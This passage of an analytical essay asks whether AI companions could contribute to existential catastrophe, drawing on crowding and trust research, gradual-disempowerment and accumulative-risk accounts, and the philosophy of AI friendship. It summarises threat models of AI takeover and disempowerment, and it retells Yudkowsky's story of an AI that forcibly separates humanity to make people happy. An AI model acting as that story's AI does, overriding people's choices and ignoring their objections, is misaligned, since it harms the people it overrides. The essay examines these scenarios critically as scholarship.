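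*Escaping the Laboratory* (2009), by the historians Edmund Ramsden and Jon Adams, traces the influence of Calhoun's work and describes how research on people failed to support the simple claim that crowding causes social collapse. The psychologist Jonathan Freedman put volunteers in crowded rooms for hours at a time and found little general harm. The amount of unwanted contact seemed to matter more than the number of people, and people can control such contact with walls, manners and laws. Calhoun was more hopeful than his reputation suggests, and spent much of his career looking for ways to design buildings and communities that would prevent such a collapse.

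The biology is also a weak basis for a forecast. Universe 25 was a single colony with no comparison group, and its eight founders were almost genetically identical because they came from an inbred laboratory strain. People differ widely in how much they want children and how easily they give up on other people, so some would probably keep having families in conditions that deter most. Other researchers have had different results. In the 1950s, Peter Crowcroft and F. P. Rowe kept wild house mice in crowded pens and found that females that had stopped breeding started again once they had more room.

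Population density may still have some connection with human births. The demographers Wolfgang Lutz, Maria Rita Testa and Dustin Penn compared 145 countries in 2006 and found that fertility tended to be lower where people lived closer together. Higher housing costs in crowded places could explain this. The finding isn't evidence that people in Seoul or Singapore have lost the ability to court or care for a baby, and most children in both cities grow up healthy.

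### How weaker bonds could make other disasters worse

AI companions could increase the risk of an existential catastrophe by leaving societies less able to deal with other threats.

Friendships and family ties could help a society in a crisis. People can get news and warnings from friends and relatives, and ask them for a bed, a loan or a lift out of a flooded town. People who expect to meet again also have a reason to keep their promises, which may teach them that strangers can be trusted too. WHO says that communities with strong social bonds tend to be safer and to cope better with disasters.

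The Kobe earthquake of 1995 trapped tens of thousands of people in collapsed buildings. The disaster researcher Yoshiaki Kawata estimated that neighbours and relatives, rather than the fire service, police or army, pulled out more than three quarters of those rescued. People who knew their neighbours knew which room they slept in, and so where to search. A city where everyone spent the evening with a private AI might have fewer such rescuers, though rescue robots might eventually make up for the loss.

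Trust seems to matter in epidemics as well. In a 2022 Lancet study, the COVID-19 National Preparedness Collaborators compared 177 countries and territories and found lower infection rates where more people said that others could be trusted. They estimated that if every country had been as trusting as Denmark, the world would have had about 40% fewer infections. That is a large effect for a survey question, and high-trust countries also differ from others in ways that are hard to adjust for. Trust had no clear link with the share of infected people who died.

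It is less certain that losing close relationships would lower trust in strangers. The economists Alberto Alesina and Paola Giuliano found that people with the strongest family ties tend to trust outsiders less and take less part in politics, perhaps because they rely on relatives instead. Sweden has one of the world's highest shares of people living alone and one of the highest levels of trust. AI companions might therefore do more harm by replacing fellow club members, colleagues and casual acquaintances than by replacing family, because people outside the family teach us to deal with others unlike ourselves.

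### Accumulative risk and gradual disempowerment

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes "decisive" from "accumulative" risk. In a decisive catastrophe, one sudden event, such as a takeover by a superintelligent AI, kills everyone or permanently ruins humanity's prospects. In an accumulative one, many smaller disruptions weaken societies over time until a shock they could once have absorbed causes a collapse they can't recover from.

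Kasirzadeh illustrates this with an imagined world in 2040. AI-generated lies have made public debate almost impossible, governments watch everyone, automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and criminals can take over the smart devices in people's homes. Then a cyberattack that uses AI cuts the power on three continents. Markets crash and riots break out. Governments that no longer trust each other can't coordinate a response, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

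In this scenario, Kasirzadeh mentions only in passing that AI assistants serve as social companions, and doesn't say that people have given up relationships with each other. Trust between people does break down, mainly because AI can convincingly imitate friends and colleagues. Someone who has received two fake calls imitating her brother may stop believing him when he really calls, even if she has never wanted an AI friend. The deaths would come from blackouts, hunger and war.

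Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have often collapsed without humanity dying out. She replies that today's world is far more connected than the Roman or Mayan one, as the rapid spread of Covid showed. This is a good reason to expect a collapse to spread further than in the past, but a weaker reason to expect extinction, because the people least connected to the global economy would be hurt least if it failed. Covid was also a global shock from which every country recovered.

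*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives human relationships a larger role. It argues that economies, governments and cultures have served people reasonably well because they couldn't work without people. Firms need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. If AI systems took over these roles, even without plotting against anyone, institutions would have less reason to give people what they want, and people would have less power to demand it.

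In discussing culture, they say people adopt AI partly because few of us have easy access to "limitless affection, patience, and understanding" from other humans, and AI can supply it. They expect AI to fill the roles of partner, therapist, adviser and colleague for many people. They consider this "not obviously bad in and of itself", but they worry that people would lose control over which ideas and customs spread.

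They also identify a safeguard that AI could remove. In the past, a way of life that badly harmed its followers tended to die out with them. The Shakers, an American religious movement, required celibacy and could grow only by winning converts and adopting children. They had several thousand members in the 19th century and now have almost none. If AI systems could sustain a culture and recruit for it without human followers, a similar movement might keep winning converts long after its early members had died childless. This would weaken one of the main reasons to expect humanity to survive low birth rates, which is that communities with children outlast those without.

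Even so, in the worst case that Kulveit and colleagues describe, people die from economic causes rather than from the loss of relationships. AI systems outbid humans for land, energy and raw materials, and firms stop producing what people need to live because people have no money to buy it. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) turns this scenario into a flow chart that starts with AI taking people's jobs, ends with people unable to afford to survive, and doesn't include relationships. Kulveit and colleagues also quote a forecast by the AI researcher Andrew Critch, who gave a 50% chance that humanity would gradually hand control of the Earth to AI and die out as a result. Critch named pollution, resource depletion and armed conflict as possible causes.

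| Account | Part played by lost relationships | What kills people |
|---|---|---|
| Kasirzadeh | Fakes and manipulation destroy trust | Failed infrastructure and war |
| Kulveit and colleagues | AI partners and friends help AI take over culture | Lack of food, energy and other necessities |
| *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* | None | Poverty after AI takes people's jobs |
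| Critch, as quoted by Kulveit and colleagues | None | Pollution, exhausted resources or war |

None of the four accounts depends on AI companions. If AI provided only companionship, people would keep their jobs, armies and farms, and none of these disasters would follow.

### Would people resist?

Jedlička criticises Kasirzadeh, as well as Kulveit and colleagues, for describing societies that slide toward disaster with little resistance as each problem makes the others worse. He argues that new technology has often provoked organised resistance, from the English textile workers who smashed machines in 1811 and 1812 to the Hollywood writers who went on strike in 2023, partly over AI. He also doubts that the decline would be global, because the United States, China and the European Union regulate AI so differently.

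He expects AI relationships in particular to divide people. Some would grow attached to their AI companions and defend the companies that provide them. Others would feel controlled or watched and rebel, as people often do when they think someone is taking away their freedom. He imagines political conflict between "AI-loyalists" and "anti-AI radicals".

China's rules on AI companions support part of this criticism, since the government intervened while only a small share of people were using the companions. But Jedlička concedes that the machine-breakers had little lasting effect, and warns that humanity's luck with past technologies may not hold for this one. Kulveit and colleagues also anticipate protest, but argue that governments with AI police and surveillance could stop it before it became effective, and that countries that held back would fall behind those that didn't.

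Losing relationships to AI could make it harder for a society to organise against a threat, because people usually join protests with their friends. The sociologist Doug McAdam studied people who applied to join Freedom Summer, a dangerous campaign to register Black voters in Mississippi in 1964. Those who went had much closer ties to other volunteers than those who dropped out, although both groups believed in the cause. If AI companions replaced the friendships through which people recruit and encourage each other, a society might recognise a danger and still fail to act together against it. Nobody has tested whether heavy users of AI companions are less likely to protest, vote or join a union.

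### What would show that the contribution is large

Even if AI companions raise the risk of an existential catastrophe, the increase may be too small to matter much compared with other dangers. If the chance of catastrophe in the next century were 10% without companions and 10.1% with them, the extra tenth of a percentage point would still be a lot with the whole future at stake, but reducing the other dangers would probably do far more good. If the chance with companions were 15%, they would be among the most serious threats humanity faces. Nobody can observe these probabilities directly, so researchers have to study the links between companions and catastrophe one at a time.

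Researchers can start by testing whether AI companions reduce cooperation at all. Studies of AI use have mostly measured loneliness and time spent with others. Researchers could also ask users whether they trust strangers, and have them play games in which each player decides whether to risk real money on another's honesty. They would need to follow people over time, because trust was falling long before chatbots. In 1972, 46% of Americans said that most people could be trusted, and by 2018 only 34% did. A further fall in the 2030s would be weak evidence that AI companions were responsible, unless trust fell faster among people or places that adopted them earlier for reasons unrelated to trust.

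Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking how common and how deep relationships between humans and AI become. That would help, but it wouldn't measure whether people cooperate less as a result. If millions of people in a country had AI partners and the country still had as many blood donors, volunteers and voters as before, the worry about lost cooperation would look mistaken.

Researchers would also need to show that cooperation among ordinary people affects the disasters most likely to end humanity. Such cooperation clearly helps after an earthquake, but a few leaders could start a nuclear war, or a few scientists could make a dangerous virus, even in a country where everyone knows their neighbours. Weaker bonds would affect these risks mostly through politics, for example if lonely voters were more drawn to reckless leaders, or if officials who relied on AI advisers no longer knew their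 counterparts abroad. Private meetings between Robert Kennedy, the US president's brother, and the Soviet ambassador Anatoly Dobrynin helped to settle the Cuban missile crisis of 1962.

The last step, from a disaster to one that humanity can't recover from, is the hardest to study. The Black Death killed between a third and a half of Europe's people in the 14th century. Many towns blamed Jews for it and massacred them, and many of the sick died alone because their families had fled. Cooperation broke down badly, yet Europe's population eventually recovered. A future pandemic could be deadlier, and trust might then determine whether a few per cent of people survived or none. To test that, researchers would have to model specific disasters, vary how many people follow quarantine rules, share food or keep the power stations running, and see whether those differences ever determine whether anyone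 survives.

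## If people survive but stop relating to one another

In a hypothetical world in 2400, eight billion people are healthy, but no two of them are close. Artificial wombs keep the population steady, and AI carers raise the children well. Adults are polite to each other at work, then go home to AI partners and confide in AI friends. Hardly anyone is lonely, and most people say they are happy. When a woman dies at ninety, her AI partner arranges the funeral, and no human misses her.

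In this scenario, nobody dies early and the species is in no danger, but many people would still feel that something terrible had happened. If the loss of relationships were drastic and permanent, it could count as an existential catastrophe under Bostrom's and Ord's definitions.

### What has this world lost?

In 1974, the philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a machine that could give people any experiences they liked. Many people say they wouldn't plug in, which suggests they want to have friends, not just feel as if they do. But when the philosopher Felipe De Brigard later asked students to suppose they were already in such a machine and could leave, nearly half chose to stay. Some of our horror at the world of 2400 may therefore be attachment to what we know, and the people living in it might be just as horrified that we marry partners who may stop loving us.

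How much this world has lost depends on what makes the human future valuable. In *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, the philosopher Émile Torres (2025) describes "equivalence views", on which extinction is bad only because of the suffering and early deaths it causes. By that standard, the world of 2400 has little wrong with it. On "further-loss views", extinction is also bad because of the future it prevents. Utilitarians who want as much happiness as possible across all of time hold the best-known of these views. They regard extinction as an enormous loss, but they would find little wrong with a world of eight billion contented people.

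In *Why prevent human extinction?*, Fanciullo argues against valuing humanity for anything beyond the welfare of future lives. If he is right, the world of 2400 is worse than ours only if its people are worse off. Anyone who thinks those people have lost a great deal must either reject his view or believe that a life without human love goes badly even for a person who enjoys it.

### Partners made to order

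Yudkowsky wrote about a milder version of this world in a January 2009 online essay. He was replying to a joke that most people would be better off living in a volcano lair with "catgirls", a word he used for any romantic partner that isn't conscious. He objected that romance is one of the most complicated things people do, because each partner has to deal with another mind and shares its joys and hurts. He argued that if people got the same pleasure from something without a mind, human life would become simpler and poorer.

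Yudkowsky thought the temptation came from evolution. Men and women need each other to have children, but natural selection didn't shape either sex to make the other happy, so a partner designed for that purpose could easily do better. He imagined men and women retreating to opposite sides of the galaxy with their ideal partners. He found this "kind of sad". He preferred changing both sexes' behaviour or desires a little, and guessed that this could remove 90% of the needless frustration for many people.

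One reader pointed out that a designed partner can be complex, just as a chess program with no mind can be a difficult opponent. Some complexity, such as that of divorce, also isn't worth keeping. Yudkowsky admitted that he couldn't show why his wish for humankind to stay together should bind anyone who didn't share it.

The next day he published a short story in which the designed partners are conscious. An AI told to make people happy, subject to 107 precautions, has moved every man to Mars and every woman somewhere far away. It has created new partners for them who suit them better than any human could, and it expects people to be considerably happier within about a week. Stephen, a happily married man, objects, but the AI's maker never gave it a reason to care about such objections. One of the precautions shuts the AI down when 90% of humanity wants it dead. This happens within minutes,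 but the men and women remain separated.

Stephen's new partner has feelings and is appalled by what the AI has done, so the problem with this world can't be that she lacks consciousness. The AI has taken Helen and their daughter from him by force, and made him break a promise he meant to keep. These objections are strong, but they don't apply to people who freely choose AI partners, or who grow up in 2400 and never had a human partner to lose. The men on Mars still have each other as friends, whereas the people of 2400 have no close human ties.

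Some readers defended the world in the story. Yudkowsky wondered how bad he would have to make a utopia before people stopped doing so.

### Is this a kind of extinction?

Torres (2023) distinguishes three kinds of extinction in *AI and the threat of "human extinction"*. Terminal extinction means that our species dies out forever. Final extinction means that it also leaves no successors. In normative extinction, humanity has successors, but they lack something they ought to have. For example, if unconscious machines replaced us, many people would think the future had lost all its value.

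Torres uses these terms to explain the views of transhumanists and others who would welcome the right kind of successor. Torres is highly critical of those views. The people of 2400 aren't successors in this sense, because they belong to our species. To call their situation normative extinction, we would have to extend the term to later generations of humans who lack something important.

That extension makes it too easy to declare humanity extinct. A medieval monk might say that humanity is already extinct because so many people have lost their faith. The people of 2400 may still be able to love each other, even if they never do. Calling them extinct expresses how bad their way of life seems, but someone with a different view of what people ought to have wouldn't call them extinct.

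Nir Eisikovits, a philosopher at the University of Massachusetts Boston, makes a more modest claim in an essay reprinted as Scientific American's *AI Is an Existential Threat* (2023). He thinks AI is an existential danger "in the philosophical rather than apocalyptic sense", because it can weaken abilities and experiences that people consider essential to being human. His examples are making judgments, coming across things by chance, and learning to think critically by writing. As people leave more decisions to algorithms, they get less practice at making them and become worse at it. He expects humans to survive but to live poorer lives.

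Eisikovits also wrote that AI was nowhere near able to plan and carry out complicated tasks, which is no longer true. His point about practice doesn't depend on that claim, and it may apply to relationships too. Someone who never has to apologise to a friend may become bad at apologising. But he describes gradual erosion and doesn't claim it would be permanent.

### The argument in three premises

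For the loss of human relationships to be an existential catastrophe without extinction, three things would have to be true:

1. Human relationships have a great value that relationships with AI cannot supply.
2. Nearly everyone loses them.
3. The loss is permanent.

If AI relationships were as good as human ones, people would have exchanged one good thing for another. If most people kept their human relationships, or regained them after a century, the harm could be immense without being existential.

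### Can AI supply what people give each other?

Aristotle thought that in the best kind of friendship, each person wishes the other well for the other's own sake. In an essay for IEET, a think tank on the ethics of technology, the philosopher John Danaher set out the usual argument that robots can't be friends of this kind. Such friends must share values and concerns, present themselves honestly, be roughly equal, and interact in many parts of life. Lesser friendships require less, so you can still enjoy playing tennis with someone who lies about his job.

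AI companions don't seem to meet several of these conditions. A user who can delete her AI friend isn't its equal, and a company that can rewrite the AI has power over them both. *Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation* (2025) points out that paid helpers can do kind things too, and that care between friends also requires concern for the other's well-being. Each friend responds to what the other needs. If an AI has no needs, its user can't look after it, even if she wants to.

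Danaher set out the argument to reject it. In *The Philosophical Case for Robot Friendship*, he argues that robots can plausibly be friends even by Aristotle's standard. He says we can't see into our human friends' minds, so we judge their goodwill by how consistently they behave, and it would be arbitrary to hold a robot that behaves the same way to a higher standard.

The Oxford Institute for Ethics in AI's *Can AI friends escape the charge of parasociality or inauthenticity?* criticises defences of this kind. Some writers assume that an AI can be caring or kind, but the dispute is about whether it has the inner life those qualities require. Danaher's argument avoids that assumption, but it gives behaviour too much weight. We believe other people have feelings partly because they have bodies and brains like ours. A chatbot learned to talk about affection from people who felt it, so it could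 produce the same words without feeling anything.

Other traditions require less of a good relationship than Aristotle did. *The Illusion of Friendship* (2026) notes that Epicurean philosophy allows that relationships can be valuable without being fully mutual, such as those between mentors and students. Confucian ethics gives great weight to unequal ties, such as those between parents and children, and puts less emphasis on judging people's inner intentions. But a parent and a child both have feelings, even though their duties differ. These traditions show that a good relationship can be unequal, but not that it can be good when only one side has a mind.

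*It's Friendship, Jim, but Not as We Know It* treats friendship as a matter of degree and argues that people could in theory have some degree of friendship with today's social robots. If so, the people of 2400 would have lost some but not all of what friendship offers.

People in love with an AI often find the relationship real enough. Pang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Amplifier Effect*, interviewed 30 members of a Chinese-language online community who had romantic relationships with AI. Some found these more satisfying than their relationships with people, but the AI could not provide a physical body, a shared home life or recognition from others. Engineers may eventually supply the body and help make a shared home life possible, and everyone in 2400 would recognise an AI partner. These gaps may therefore be temporary, but if the AI felt nothing for its partner, that gap would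 remain.

If AI had experiences of its own, the case for relationships with AI would be much stronger. The woman who died at ninety, for example, would have left behind someone who missed her. Some philosophers argue that a future AI could in many cases be a better friend than a human, because it could have real goodwill and more patience. If they are right, a world of human-AI couples might contain at least as much love as ours.

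It would also raise a new moral problem. A human partner's love means something partly because they could have chosen someone else. If a company designs a conscious being to adore its customer and never leave, the relationship looks more like servitude than marriage. The people of 2400 might then be seriously wronging their partners, whether or not they had lost much themselves.

Another argument for human relationships doesn't depend on what AI feels. Finneron-Burns, in *‘Humanity’*, draws on the philosopher Bernard Williams to suggest that some things may matter from our point of view even if they make no difference to the universe. We feel a kinship with other humans, so it may matter to us that people love each other, much as it matters to a family that its members stay in touch. This gives us a good reason to want human relationships to continue, but a weaker reason to say that people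 who no longer feel that kinship have suffered a catastrophe.

The first premise is therefore plausible if AI has no experiences, because eight billion people would be loving something that could not love them back. If AI does have experiences, the premise is much harder to defend.

### Would nearly everyone lose them?

AI relationships can add to human contact, but they can also replace it when a chatbot is easier to reach than a person. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), a study of teenagers who rely too heavily on companion chatbots, finds that these relationships are a distinct kind and not merely a substitute for friendship, therapy or romance.

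Pang and colleagues cite a report that Replika had more than ten million registered users by 2023, about 40% of whom described their AI as a romantic partner or spouse. That is far more than Kuyda's comment about a "small number" of romantic users suggests. Even so, four million people are only about one in 2,000 of the world's population, and some will also have human partners.

A single community that kept having children could prevent extinction, but it wouldn't prevent a drastic loss if the other 99% of humanity gave up close human relationships. An existential catastrophe of this kind is therefore easier to bring about than extinction, provided that the loss lasts.

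### What could make the loss permanent?

People might lose the skills that human relationships require. A generation raised by endlessly patient machines could find other people unbearable and have nobody to teach it how to tolerate them. But later generations wouldn't inherit this loss biologically, and children who met might rediscover friendship on their own. Something similar happened with language in Nicaragua, where most deaf people grew up apart from each other, without a shared language, until the late 1970s. When new schools in Managua brought deaf children together, the children began to create their own sign language, although no adult had taught them one.

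People might also stop wanting human company, but wants can change quickly. In his 2009 essay, Yudkowsky recalled a friend who wanted to spend a million years with catgirls. Yudkowsky told him he would get bored, and the friend replied that he would alter his brain to prevent it. A couple of years later, the friend had changed his mind about the idea.

The loss of human relationships could become permanent if people altered their brains or controlled which embryos were born. People with ordinary brains can tire of a habit, but people who had removed their capacity for boredom, or for missing each other, might never want that capacity back. In a world that relied on artificial wombs, whoever ran them could choose embryos likely to grow into people content with machines for company. Both changes would require far more than good AI companions.

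A dictator might use AI companions to keep people apart, because friends can plot together. If AI surveillance made such a regime impossible to overthrow, human relationships might never recover. But a permanent worldwide tyranny would be an existential catastrophe even if people kept their relationships, and AI companions would be only one of its tools.

Artificial wombs would also slow the recovery that might otherwise come from communities with large families. In the earlier example, a fast-growing minority that starts as 1% of people outnumbers the shrinking majority after about 125 years. If artificial wombs kept the majority at a constant size, the minority would need about 340 years, assuming that all its children stayed and there was room for them.

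Perhaps people could return to each other at any time, but every generation would choose not to. If they knew what human relationships were like and still preferred AI for thousands of years, their choice would be some evidence that they weren't missing much. If they stayed away because they didn't know what human relationships were like, they could learn about them from old novels and films, and a few curious people would probably try forming them. The more valuable human relationships are, the more likely those people would be to continue and to persuade others.

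The first and third premises are therefore hard to reconcile unless something stops people from finding out what they have lost or acting on it. Anyone making the argument needs to identify that obstacle. An addictive product could be one for a while, but to remain one it would have to addict every new generation.

### Two meanings of "the end of humanity"

Finneron-Burns shows how easily the word "humanity" changes meaning. She defines it as human bodies with reason, culture and flourishing, and she thinks humanity can end while human beings are still alive. In one of her examples, a disaster leaves only one man and one woman, who can survive but cannot rebuild the population. In another, a virus destroys everyone's ability to reason. In a third, everyone lives a wretched life, perhaps under a world dictatorship.

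The people of 2400 have bodies, reason and culture. She mentions social relationships as part of flourishing, but doesn't say whether they must be with other humans, so her definition doesn't settle whether humanity has ended in 2400. Her definition also has the odd implication that extinction needn't be permanent, since humanity would have gone extinct and come back if a dictatorship made everyone wretched for fifty years and then fell.

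Even specialists use these words differently. In the 2023 article, Torres allows for successors after a terminal extinction, but a comment on a survey in the discussion on Daily Nous' *What Do Philosophers Think About Human Extinction?* uses the term only for cases where humanity leaves no successors. In *Four Key Concepts in Existential Health Care Ethics*, Torres (2025) writes that "I oppose human extinction" means nothing until the speaker explains what would count as extinction.

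The change of meaning can make a weak argument about AI companions look strong. Suppose someone says that humanity will end if people stop loving each other, and that the end of humanity is the worst thing that could happen. The first claim is plausible if "humanity" means a way of life, and the second if it means the species. Together they seem to show that AI companions threaten our survival, but the argument works only if the word means the same thing both times. Kuyda's warning can cause this confusion because she spoke of the destruction of civilisation while describing people who were physically thriving.

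The same confusion can distort probabilities. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 5% chance that most people will give up close human relationships for at least a century, and a 0.01% chance that the species will die out as a result. If a newspaper reports this as "a 5% chance that AI companions will end humanity", readers who take "end" to mean extinction will think the risk is 500 times higher than the forecaster does.
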